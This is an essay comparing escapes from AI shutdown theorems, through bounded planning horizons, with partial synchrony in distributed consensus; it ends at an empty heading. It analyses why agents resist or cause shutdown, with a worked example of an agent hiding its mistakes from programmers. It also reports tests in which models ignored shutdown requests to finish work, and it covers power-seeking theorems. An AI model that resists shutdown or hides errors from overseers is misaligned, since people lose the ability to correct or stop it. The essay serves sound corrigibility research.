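# Bounded planning horizons as an escape from shutdown theorems: the comparison with partial synchrony in distributed computing

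## The two problems: agreeing despite failures, and shutting down on request

Distributed computing is the study of separate computers that work on a common task and communicate only by sending messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved its most famous negative result in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure guarantees that the computers will ever agree on an answer. Engineers still build systems that reach agreement, mostly by assuming that messages will eventually start to arrive on time. This assumption is called partial synchrony.

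AI safety researchers have proved similar results about shutting machines down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) showed that artificial agents meeting a few conditions that look harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their off-switch, even when they must give up something they value to do so. These theorems assume that the agent cares at least somewhat about the future, so one possible escape is to build agents that care only about a short stretch of time ahead, or to accept safety guarantees that hold only eventually or only for a fixed number of steps. Whether this escape works in the same way as partial synchrony depends on the details of the proofs in both fields.

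### Agreement among computers that may crash

Consensus is the problem of getting separate computers to settle on one common value although some of them may fail. Take a bank that keeps its ledger on three machines, A, B and C. For each transfer, all three must record it (call this 1) or all three must discard it (0), or else the copies drift apart. Each machine starts with its own proposal, 0 or 1. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, list three requirements:

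- Agreement: all machines output the same value.
- Validity: the value was the proposal of at least one machine.
- Termination: every machine that keeps working eventually outputs a value.

Suppose A and B propose 1 and C proposes 0. Each machine could send its proposal to the other two, wait until it has all three, and take the majority. This works if the machines are reliable, but if C crashes before it sends anything, A and B wait forever and termination fails. Each machine could instead decide as soon as it has two proposals, including its own, with ties going to 0. But then A may receive B's message first and decide 1, while B receives C's message first, has a tie and decides 0, so agreement fails.

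Agreement and validity are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run that violates one of them does so at a definite moment, such as when B writes 0 after A has written 1. Termination requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite period without a decision can show that it has been violated. It is still a necessary requirement, because a procedure under which no machine ever decides anything satisfies both agreement and validity.

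The 1985 theorem applies to every procedure of this kind. Fischer and colleagues assumed an asynchronous system, a network with no upper limit on how long a message may take. The network delivers every message intact and exactly once, though in any order. The machines run deterministic programs, have no synchronized clocks, and cannot detect that another machine has stopped. At most one machine crashes, and a crashed machine simply stops. The theorem is that if a protocol never produces two different decisions, and each of 0 and 1 is a possible decision for some starting proposals, then the protocol has a run in which no machine ever decides, even though at most one machine crashes and every message to a working machine is delivered.

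These demands on the protocol are weaker than the three in the list. The proof needs only that some machine eventually decides. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* points out that it also replaces validity with a much weaker non-triviality condition. The weaker demands make the impossibility result stronger, because a protocol that cannot meet them cannot meet the full list either.

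### How the proof works

A snapshot of the whole system records the internal state of every machine and every message still in transit. A snapshot is open if both decisions can still follow from it, and settled if only one can. (The 1985 terms are "bivalent" and "univalent".) A snapshot may be settled long before any machine has output a value.

Some starting snapshot is open. Suppose instead that three machines, A, B and C, can start with proposals 000, 001, 011 or 111, and that all four snapshots are settled. By validity, 000 leads to 0 and 111 leads to 1, so two neighbours in this list lead to different decisions. Say they are 001 and 011, which differ only in B's proposal. If B stops before taking a step, A and C have the same information in both cases. Because the protocol tolerates one crash, they must decide without B, and they reach the same decision both times. One of the two snapshots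 can therefore lead to a decision other than the one it was assumed to be settled on, so the four snapshots can't all be settled.

The harder step is to show that an adversary who controls the order of deliveries can keep the outcome open. We start from an open snapshot and pick any waiting message, say one addressed to B. The adversary may deliver other messages first. Suppose that this message's arrival settles the outcome no matter when it comes. Both outcomes were reachable, so there must be some event where delivering the message just before it settles on one value and delivering the message just after it settles on the other.

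If the event happens at A or C, it cannot make this difference, because events at different machines do not interact and the system ends up in the same snapshot whichever comes first. If the event happens at B, then B could stop responding at this point, and A and C would again have to decide without it. But B may only have been slow, and it can still receive the waiting message either immediately, which leads to 0, or after the other event, which leads to 1. One of these outcomes contradicts the decision A and C have already made. The supposition therefore fails in this case too, so the adversary can always deliver the message in a way that leaves the outcome open.

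The adversary then repeats this process forever. The machines take turns, each receiving the oldest message addressed to it, and the adversary arranges for every turn to end in an open snapshot. Every message eventually arrives, but no machine ever decides. Gilbert and Lynch stress that no machine crashes in this run either. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the protocol must let the other machines go on without any one machine, and they cannot tell a slow machine from a crashed one. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* state that even after ten million failed attempts to receive a message, nobody can conclude that its sender has crashed.

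The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that ordinary runs fail. Fischer and colleagues concluded that such problems may well have solutions in practice, and they called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less stringent requirements, such as termination with probability 1. They also showed that a protocol exists under which all the live machines decide, provided that every crash happens before the protocol starts and more than half of the machines are alive. Aspnes groups the later ways around the theorem under randomization, extra timing assumptions, failure detectors (components that supply information about which machines have crashed) and stronger means of synchronization. Partial synchrony is one of the timing assumptions. Each of these approaches drops one of the theorem's premises and leaves the theorem itself true.

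### Shutting down on request

The problem on the AI side concerns an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers say that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" things, and Thornley notes that this can be shorthand for acting as if it did. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its first formal treatment. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown, and does not work against it. As a small test case they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and three moments in time: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent picks whatever action has the highest expected score under a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Soares and colleagues asked for a utility function with these properties:

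1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the pressing in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build successor agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues the goal that its programmers gave it.

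A successor agent is one that another agent builds, starts or turns itself into. Thornley shortens the list and leaves out the requirement about successors. In this version, which is now in common use, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request, neither prevents nor causes the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without any instinct for survival. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An example in the style of the 2015 model shows how this happens. Suppose the agent values its normal work at 10 and a shutdown at 4, and the programmers press the button with probability 50%. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected value is 7. If it hides its mistakes from the programmers, the effort reduces the value of its work to 9, but the chance of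 a press falls to 10%. The expected value rises to 8.5, so the agent hides its mistakes. Making shutdown more attractive gives the agent a reason to cause it instead. If shutdown is worth 20, not interfering yields 15, while spending the same effort to provoke the programmers into pressing the button with probability 90% yields 18.9.

The agent loses its incentive to cause or prevent a button press only when the two values are nearly equal. Soares and colleagues tried to keep them equal by adding a correcting term to the utility function. The resulting agent would not give up anything, however small, to make its successors obey shutdown commands, which breaks the fourth requirement. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

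Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much this proves about real agents. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, so the fact that survival serves one goal does not show that the agent will on balance resist shutdown. Thorstad adds that an agent that learns people urgently want it off has reason to think that carrying on would turn out badly. Thorstad would also drop the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent that encourages people to stop it before it does something catastrophic is not misbehaving. The objection seems logically right, because having a goal does not imply resistance without further premises about what else the agent values. It is less reassuring as engineering advice, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that an agent shares its users' wishes. Thornley set out to study shutdown for that reason.

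Current models usually stop when told to, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting, and the highest rate for a single model was 11.7%. Some models verified that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, citing unfinished work.

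### How far ahead an agent cares

An agent that resists shutdown spends effort now to gain utility later, in the time that a shutdown would have taken away. How much the agent values that later utility now depends on its patience, its willingness to give up some utility now for more later.

The usual way to set an agent's patience is with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. A reward *n* steps away is therefore worth γⁿ times what it would be worth now. For example, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 35 now if γ = 0.9, and about 0.1 if γ = 0.5.

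The planning horizon is the stretch of future time whose outcomes affect the agent's choices. An agent with a horizon of five steps will take a reward of 1 at step five over a reward of 1,000 at step six, because it ignores step six. Discounting instead reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. At γ = 0.9, all rewards from the 44th step onward carry less than 1% of the total weight, so in practice the agent behaves much as if it had a horizon somewhere before that step.

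An episode is a stretch of interaction with a defined end, over which reward is added up. For example, if each episode is one game of chess and a win earns a reward of 1, a move that loses the game earns 0, even if it unsettles the opponent for the next game. An agent's horizon is part of how it makes choices, so it need not match the episode, which is part of the set-up in which people train or run the agent. An agent that cares only about the current step or the current episode is called myopic.

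An agent earns 1 unit of reward per step, and its operators plan to switch it off at step 20. It can give up 1 unit now to disable the switch and keep earning indefinitely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the extra rewards are worth about 82 units today, and with γ = 0.9 about 1.2, so in both cases the agent disables the switch. With γ = 0.8 they are worth about 0.06, so it leaves the switch alone. Any agent with a ten-step horizon also leaves the switch alone, however large the rewards after step 20.

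Thornley holds that to be sure an agent will not manipulate its button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one condition of the theorems. Computer scientists dealt with the 1985 result in the same way. Thornley names impatience as one candidate, but even minimally patient agents will in some cases make sacrifices to manipulate the button, and agents with no more patience than that are of little use. Message delay is also a property of a network that engineers can measure and improve, whereas concern for the future is a property of the agent itself, and much of what makes an agent worth building depends on it. It is therefore unclear whether designers can give up the premise that the agent cares about the distant future.

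## How partial synchrony makes consensus possible

Engineers still needed computers to agree despite crashes after the 1985 impossibility theorem for asynchronous systems. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, calls the theorem worrisome for this reason and describes the search for a way around it. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer presented the solution in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), where they studied networks between asynchronous and synchronous ones. In a synchronous network, message delay has a known limit that designers can build into the protocol.

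### Two versions of the assumption

Dwork and colleagues write the delay limit as Δ. They call communication partially synchronous in either of these cases:

- Δ exists and holds from the start, but the designers do not know its value.
- The designers know Δ, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, the global stabilization time (GST). Before GST the network may deliver messages late or lose them.

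If a designer guesses a limit and counts any machine that misses it as crashed, a guess that is too low may soon leave every machine counted as faulty. The requirements of consensus don't cover what faulty machines decide, so they would then guarantee nothing.

The GST version assumes that a network becomes reliable at one moment and stays reliable forever, which no network does. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Flavours of partial synchrony* (2019), this assumption stands in for a more plausible picture, in which a network is stable perhaps 99% of the time and delays have no useful limit during a crisis such as a denial-of-service attack. Designers can then choose a moderate Δ and accept that delays will sometimes exceed it. Shraer notes in *Timeliness, Failure-Detectors, and Consensus Performance* (2006) that the longest delays in some networks exceed the average by two orders of magnitude,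 so a protocol that always allowed for the longest delay would spend most of its time waiting.

### Proposals, locks and acknowledgements

The simplest of the 1988 protocols handles crashes of up to t of its N machines. It requires N ≥ 2t + 1, so that a majority always survives. The machines work in numbered rounds and ignore any message that arrives after its round has ended. Each phase lasts four rounds, and the machines take turns leading phases.

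The protocol depends on locks. A machine that locks a value records the value and the number of the current phase. A value is acceptable to a machine if the machine holds no lock on a different value. Each phase then runs as follows:

1. Every machine sends the leader a list of the values acceptable to it.
2. If at least N − t machines, including the leader, list the same value, the leader proposes that value to everyone.
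3. Each machine that receives the proposal locks the value and sends an acknowledgement. If the leader collects at least t + 1 acknowledgements, it decides the value.
4. The machines tell each other which locks they hold. A machine drops its lock if it learns of a lock on a different value from the same phase or a later one.

To protect validity, a machine lists only values that it has identified as legitimate outcomes. At the start, the only such value is its own proposal, and it identifies others from notes attached to every message. If all machines start with 1, no list ever contains 0.

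### A run with three machines and one crash

In the bank example, machines A and B start with 1 and C starts with 0. At most one machine may crash, so N − t and t + 1 both equal 2. A leader therefore needs two lists to propose a value and two acknowledgements to decide it. Suppose GST falls at round 9, and none of the machines can detect it.

A leads phase 1 (rounds 1 to 4). B's list arrives on time, and A proposes 1, which is acceptable to both machines. The network delays the proposal to B and C, so only A locks 1. A cannot decide with only its own acknowledgement. In round 4 B and C exchange messages and learn that both 0 and 1 are legitimate, but A's report of its lock reaches them too late.

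B leads phase 2 (rounds 5 to 8). C sends its list to B and then crashes. Both values are acceptable to B and C, and B arbitrarily chooses 0. The proposal reaches A too late, so only B locks 0, and again nobody decides. The network also delays the messages about locks in round 8. A and B now hold conflicting locks, and neither can detect whether C has crashed.

Phase 3 (rounds 9 to 12) belongs to C, so no process proposes a value. But GST has arrived, and A and B learn of each other's locks in round 12. B's lock comes from a later phase, so A drops its lock and B keeps its lock on 0.

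The value 0 is acceptable to both surviving machines when A leads phase 4. A proposes 0, both machines lock it, and A decides 0 in round 15. B decides 0 in round 19, when it leads phase 5.

Dwork and colleagues prove that every working machine decides by round GST + 4(N + 1), which is round 25 here. In their implementation a round lasts N + Δ steps, N for sending and Δ for receiving. If Δ is 10, the 16 rounds after GST take 208 steps. The delay limit can then fail again without harm, so the model assumes that it holds forever only for convenience. Later protocols need less time. Shraer reports that when all links are on time after stabilization, three rounds are enough and no protocol can guarantee fewer.

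The locks matter most if a machine decides early. Suppose B had received A's proposal in phase 1. A would then have decided 1 in round 3, well before GST, and both A and B would hold locks on 1. To propose 0 in phase 2, B would need two machines to which 0 is acceptable, and there is only C. The same argument works for any N. At least t + 1 machines lock the decided value, so at most N − t − 1 remain, one fewer than the N − t needed to propose a different value. The locks stay in place because a machine drops a lock only after some machine has locked a different value in the same phase or a later one. A leader proposes only one value per phase, and the first different proposal in a later phase would need N − t machines without locks on the decided value.

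### Moving between the two versions

If the designers do not know Δ, the same protocol works with rounds that grow longer. Round r lasts N + r steps, so every round from round Δ onward is long enough, and round Δ serves as GST.

A more general conversion took longer to prove. The easy direction is that a protocol for an unknown limit also works under GST, as long as messages sent early are delayed rather than lost. If GST comes at step 1,000 and Δ is 10, no message takes more than 1,010 steps, so 1,010 serves as the unknown limit. Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues (2024), in *Brief Announcement*, proved the other direction by slowing down the machines' clocks. If a protocol expects messages to arrive within 1 unit of time after GST, its clock can be made to show √t when the real time is t. If the true limit is 9, a message sent at time 16 arrives by time 25, while the clock moves only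 from 4 to 5. Messages sent later take even less time on this clock. The result covers properties that depend on the order of events rather than on measured time, such as agreement and termination, but not speed.

Some protocols still depend on the details of the assumption. Abraham, Efron and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Synchrony variants*, separate three cases: messages sent before GST all arrive by GST + Δ, they may stay delayed for longer, or the network may lose them. Several widely used protocols keep all their guarantees in all three cases. But in Simplex, a recent protocol, a machine can vote only after receiving certificates for earlier failed attempts. If the network loses those certificates and no machine resends them, Simplex may never terminate.

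### How many faults a protocol can tolerate

Dwork and colleagues also considered Byzantine faults, in which a machine may behave arbitrarily, for example by reporting 0 to one machine and 1 to another. The table gives the number of machines, N, that a protocol needs to tolerate t faults.

| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number of faults | N ≥ 2t + 1 | not even one fault |
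| Byzantine, with unforgeable signatures | any number of faults | N ≥ 3t + 1 | not even one fault |
| Byzantine, without signatures | N ≥ 3t + 1 | N ≥ 3t + 1 | not even one fault |

Consensus can require more machines under partial synchrony than under full synchrony. Partial synchrony requires three machines to tolerate one crash, and four to tolerate one Byzantine fault even if the machines sign their messages.

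No protocol can avoid the need for a majority. Suppose four machines had to tolerate two crashes. A and B start with 0, C and D start with 1, and the network delays every message between the two pairs. A and B cannot wait forever, because C and D may have crashed. They must decide 0, because C and D may also have started with 0, in which case validity would rule out 1. By the same reasoning, C and D decide 1. If the messages were only late, no machine has crashed and the two pairs disagree. This cannot happen in a synchronous network, because a machine that stays silent past the time limit must have crashed.

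### Why agreement never depends on timing

The argument about locks did not use Δ. Dwork and colleagues show more generally that every protocol that solves consensus under the GST assumption preserves agreement and validity even in a fully asynchronous network, where no delay limit ever takes effect.

Suppose the protocol violated agreement in some asynchronous run, with A writing 1 at step 300 and B writing 0 at step 500. A second run could copy the first 500 steps exactly, including every late message, and have all messages arrive on time from step 501. This second run satisfies the assumption, with GST at step 501, so the protocol must be correct in it. But A and B have already disagreed, so the asynchronous run with the violation cannot exist.

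The argument does not extend to termination, because a run with no decision after 500 steps can still reach one later. Bad timing can delay a decision indefinitely but cannot produce a wrong one. With more than t Byzantine machines, however, agreement can fail.

The proof relies on the facts that a safety violation happens at a finite moment and that the assumption rules out no finite beginning of a run. The version with an unknown limit also rules out no finite beginning, because some large enough Δ fits any 500 steps. If Δ is instead assumed to be 10 from the start, one message that takes 11 steps violates the assumption whatever happens later, and the protocol's guarantees no longer apply. Constantinescu and colleagues warn that any deviation from the assumed limit can make synchronous protocols break down completely.

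### Indulgent protocols and what they cannot do

Researchers call a protocol indulgent if it tolerates arbitrarily long periods of bad timing. In *A General Characterization of Indulgence*, Guerraoui and Lynch give a general definition: a machine can never use what has happened so far in a run to rule out any future order of steps that the protocol is supposed to tolerate. In particular, no machine may take an irrevocable action because it believes another has crashed. They prove that such a protocol can use timing assumptions only to make progress, and that it remains safe if those assumptions are false.

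They also describe a protocol for two machines that is not indulgent. A decides its own value at once and writes it where B can read it. B waits until it reads A's value, which it adopts, or receives a report that A has crashed, in which case it decides its own. If the crash reports are always right, two working machines never disagree. But suppose the report comes from a timeout and A is merely slow. B then decides its own value, A has already decided a different one, and nothing later can undo the disagreement.

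Indulgent protocols have limits. Guerraoui and Raynal point out in *The Information Structure of Indulgent Consensus* that fewer than half the machines may crash, whether the protocol relies on a failure detector, a component that names a leader, or random numbers. Some problems cannot be solved by any indulgent protocol, including atomic commit, which is close to the bank example. In atomic commit, the machines must discard a transfer if any of them votes against it, and must record it if all vote for it and none fails. Suppose A and B vote for the transfer and C is silent. If C voted against it and then crashed, A and B must discard the transfer. If C voted for it and is only slow, they must record it. A and B have to decide eventually, and they cannot distinguish the two cases. Guerraoui and Lynch show that indulgent protocols cannot solve the problem even if only one machine can fail,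 and only before the protocol starts. Designers can instead solve a different problem, in which A and B may discard the transfer whenever C seems to have crashed.

Engineers have mostly accepted these drawbacks. Lynch describes the 1988 protocol as a precursor of Paxos, which applies the same method to a continuing series of decisions and has many variants in practical use. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), the award citation for the 1988 paper, credits it with the principle behind two decades of fault-tolerant systems, including the Google file system. The principle is to maintain safety at all times and make progress when the network is stable.

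### The network as an opponent

Dwork and colleagues treat the choice of delays as a game against an adversary, so their proofs do not rely on the fact that a network, unlike an AI agent that could gain from avoiding shutdown, has no goals. In both versions of the assumption, the adversary knows the protocol and picks the worst delays allowed, but the order of moves differs. With an unknown limit, the designer supplies a protocol and the adversary then names Δ. With GST, the adversary names Δ, the designer supplies a protocol, and the adversary then chooses when Δ must begin to hold.

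Trail of Bits' *Motivating global stabilization* (2021) restates the restriction as a limit on how many messages the adversary may delay. The asynchronous model lets it delay infinitely many messages, each for a finite time, while the GST assumption allows only finitely many delays. The 1985 proof then no longer applies, because its endless run needs new delays forever. A correct protocol can also reach a decision from any state that delays can produce, since the adversary chooses which state the system is in when the delays end.

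The protocol therefore tolerates any network behavior that the restriction allows, but the restriction must actually hold. Trail of Bits notes that delays in some environments are so frequent and unending that GST is meaningless. It also notes that a developer may unknowingly rely on a stronger assumption, for instance by guessing when GST will arrive.

### Three questions for a claimed parallel

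No published work seems to compare partial synchrony with corrigibility directly, so judging how close the parallel is requires comparing the proofs on both sides. Three questions apply to any proposed escape from a shutdown theorem, and each has a definite answer for partial synchrony.

1. *Which premise does the escape drop?* Partial synchrony drops the premise that message delay never has a limit. This is a premise about the network, and the requirements of agreement, validity and termination stay as they were. Other escapes relax the requirements. Lynch describes asynchronous protocols in which machines that start with different numbers settle on numbers that are only approximately equal. A bound on an agent's planning horizon drops a premise about the agent itself.

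2. *What makes the weaker premise true in practice?* Measurements show that networks deliver most messages quickly, and the limit has to hold only long enough for a decision. For an agent, the corresponding evidence would have to show that its concern for the future really is bounded, and that the bound persists for as long as the guarantee depends on it.

3. *What is lost when the weaker premise fails?* An indulgent protocol loses time, because the decision comes late or not at all, but the machines never disagree. The counterpart would be an agent that does less useful work when its bound fails and still shuts down on request. If the agent instead starts to resist shutdown, its bound resembles the fixed delay limit of a synchronous protocol, where a single late message can be enough to break agreement.

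## Which shutdown theorems depend on how much an agent cares about the future

Partial synchrony avoids the 1985 theorem because the proof relies on message delays that go on forever. Bounding an agent's planning horizon can avoid a shutdown theorem in the same way only if that theorem's proof relies on the agent caring about the distant future. Some of the proofs do, but several of the theorems apply to any agent that gives even slight weight to the next step.

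### When influencing the button costs nothing

Thornley's First Theorem deals with a moment when the agent's actions differ only in their effect on the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press at the next step with probability 50%, say. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to 10%, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to 90%. A press shuts the agent down at once. The theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions:

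- Option Set Independence: whether the agent prefers X to Y does not depend on what else it could choose.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what each action would lead to at the next step, and judges the actions by these predictions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind when probability moves from one to the other.
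- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and to cause the press if it prefers shutting down. In outline, the proof is that tampering doesn't matter to the agent in itself, so each outcome is as good after tampering as without it. The three actions then differ only in how likely they make each outcome, and by Better Chances the agent takes the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

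The proof only requires the agent to think one step ahead. The agent gives up nothing by influencing the button, so any weight on the next step is enough to determine its choice. For example, an agent with a discount factor of only 0.01 might value a step of work at 10 and shutdown at 0. Counting just the next step, it values leaving the button alone at 0.05 and preventing the press at 0.09, so it prevents the press.

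A longer but still limited horizon only delays the incentive to resist shutdown, because the horizon moves forward with the agent. When it starts work, an agent with a ten-step horizon ignores a shutdown planned for step 20. By step 15, its horizon extends about five steps past the planned shutdown, and if each step earns 1 unit of reward, the agent will give up 1 unit to disable the switch.

An agent that is indifferent to everything after the current step escapes the theorem. It can meet all six conditions, but it has no preference between carrying on and shutting down at the next step, so the theorem does not imply that it will interfere. By Better Chances, it also has no preference among the three actions.

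This indifference gives the agent no reason to protect the button. Outside Thornley's idealized setting, actions have other effects, and even a tiny immediate benefit can decide what the agent does. A cleaning robot of this kind would drive over the cable of its own off-switch if that saved effort now. Thornley notes that full corrigibility also requires the agent to repair the button, but an agent with no interest in the next step would do so only if it benefited immediately.

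### How often an agent has a preference about the button

An agent that rarely cared whether it shut down would seldom fall under the First Theorem. The Second Theorem shows why useful agents tend to care. Like the First, it assumes Option Set Independence and Transitivity, and it adds Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y, it prefers any improvement on either one to the other, and it prefers either one to anything worse than the other.

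Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run may be short or long, and in either case it may find from 0 to 5 facts. Within each length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it can't also be indifferent between that short run and a long run with 5. Each short run can therefore be paired with at most one long run to which the agent is indifferent, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

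This argument has no condition about patience, and an agent with a bounded horizon can satisfy all the conditions it does have. The bound changes what the agent's preferences are about, so an agent with a ten-step horizon counts only the facts it finds in the next ten steps. If the button would be pressed at step 20, the run with the press and the run without it can be identical over those ten steps, and the agent is then indifferent between them. It still has preferences about most pairs of runs, but interfering with the button doesn't get it anything it wants when the press is that far in the future.

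### When influencing the button has a price

In practice, an agent usually has to give something up to influence its shutdown button, because doing so takes time away from its task. The Third Theorem covers this case, and patience is one of its conditions.

Thornley describes a run by its utilities at each step, so in ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ the agent gets 6, then 2, and then shuts down. Besides Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, the theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between two runs that have the same utility at every step and shut down at the same time. It also assumes Minimal Patience, which requires that in at least one case the agent accepts less utility earlier to get more later, and refuses a similar trade in the other direction.

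For example, an agent might prefer ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, which means giving up 1 now for 3 later. It might also prefer ⟨5, 5⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩, which means turning down 1 now because it costs 3 later. Now compare ⟨5, 5⟩ with ⟨5, shutdown⟩. By Completeness there are only three possibilities:

- The agent prefers ⟨5, 5⟩. Since it likes ⟨4, 8⟩ even better, Transitivity implies that it prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩. It will give up 1 unit now to avoid the shutdown.
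- The agent prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩. Since it likes ⟨6, 2⟩ even less than ⟨5, 5⟩, it prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 2⟩. It will give up 1 unit now to bring the shutdown about.
- The agent is indifferent. Both conclusions then follow.

The general proof is the same but allows any utilities before, between and after the two steps. A more patient agent will sacrifice more for a given later gain.

In Thornley's own example, which uses larger numbers, a fact-finding agent that is at all useful should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1, even if it shuts down at step 3 in both cases. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down at step 2 and idling at step 2 before shutting down at step 3. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will give up 50 facts now to delay shutdown by one step and find 101. If the agent discounts each step by a factor γ, this requires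 only γ > 0.495.

Minimal Patience is a very weak condition. At γ = 0.01, an agent will still give up 1 unit now for 200 units at the next step, because those 200 units are worth 2 to it today. Discounting therefore never exempts an agent from the theorem, but only reduces how much it will give up to influence its shutdown button. If an agent has a fixed planning horizon, the theorem applies only to shutdowns it can foresee. Only an agent that ignores everything beyond a single step lacks Minimal Patience, and Thornley expects such an agent to be of little use. The length of a step depends on how often the agent acts, so its actions would look uncoordinated to an observer.

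Designers could still train an agent with rewards that shrink over time, and it would then leave the shutdown button alone whenever interfering meant giving up more than it was willing to lose. Thornley considers it an open question whether designers can ensure that interfering always requires a sacrifice that large.

### Theorems about most goals

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences. Another group of theorems concerns what agents would do under most of the goals they could have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that move among a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. For any assignment of rewards to states, they considered every permutation of the rewards and compared how many make one action optimal with how many make another optimal. They defined a state's power as the average reward, suitably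 scaled, that an optimal agent could obtain from there across a range of goals. The discount factor required differs from one of their results to another.

| Result | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| States with more options give the agent more power, for most goals | every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Keeping options open is optimal for most goals | every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown | γ = 1 |
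| Actions that strictly gain power at γ = 1 still do so | γ close enough to 1 |
| Optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others | γ ≈ 1 (conjecture) |

The results that hold for every γ apply only if the environment has a strict symmetry, in which one action makes available a copy of every option the other does. Even then, the strength of the tendency to avoid shutdown depends on γ. In a small example with this symmetry, an agent can switch itself off or enter a room. From that room it can move to any of nine others, and it can stay in any room forever. Each room and the off state gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance that entering the room is optimal is about 0.5 + 0.41γ, so the agent tends to avoid shutdown at every γ above 0, but only slightly when γ is small. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the rewards of the next state, and each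 action has a 50% chance of being optimal. The chance for entering the room is 54% at γ = 0.1 and approaches 91% as γ approaches 1.

The results for γ = 1 need much less symmetry. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future cares only about where it ends up. Shutdown is a single place to end up, with no way out. If other actions lead to many more final places, one of those places is best for most goals. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player caught by a ghost can reach only one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of endings. With γ below 1, rewards along the way also count and can outweigh the final place. Turner and colleagues proved that actions that gain power at γ = 1 still do so when γ is slightly lower, but they left it to future work to show that such actions also remain optimal for most goals.

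*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown leads to catastrophe only if agents think it requires completely disempowering humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give limited support to general claims about power-seeking. It adds that such results predict behavior better where agents can expect to gain near-absolute power.

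### Agents that learn their goals in training

Real agents do not have random goals, and they rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents need not act optimally to tend to seek power, as long as changes in their goals can easily redirect their choices. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) builds on this to study an agent that has learned its goal in training and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down.

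Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behavior in training. Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice in the new situation. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a new goal, which fits the training data just as well because the agent visited neither state in training. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once but receives the other state's reward at every visit. If the discounted number of visits is greater than 1, the new goal makes shutdown a bad choice.

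Krakovna and Kramar assume a high discount factor γ, but how high it must be depends on how far away the states are. If the agent needs *d* steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(*d*−1)/(1−γ). For a state one step away, this number exceeds 1 at any γ above 0, but γ must be above 0.5 for a state two steps away, about 0.82 for ten steps, and about 0.97 for a hundred. If the number exceeds 1 for *n* states, then of the goals that give the agent a preference about shutdown, at least *n*/(*n*+1) make it avoid shutdown. In a corridor of ten rooms, one step apart, two rooms meet this condition at γ = 0.6 and all ten do at γ = 0.9, so the guaranteed share of goals rises from 2/3 to 10/11.

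According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models by reinforcement learning use a discount factor of γ = 1. They can do so because each response ends after a finite number of steps, which keeps the total reward finite. In many set-ups the model gets a single reward at the end, and with γ = 1 the size of that reward does not depend on the length of the response. This is not direct evidence that models care about the distant future, because the discount factor applies only within an episode. A model trained with γ = 1 over one response could be completely indifferent to whatever comes after it.

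### A theorem stated for every discount factor

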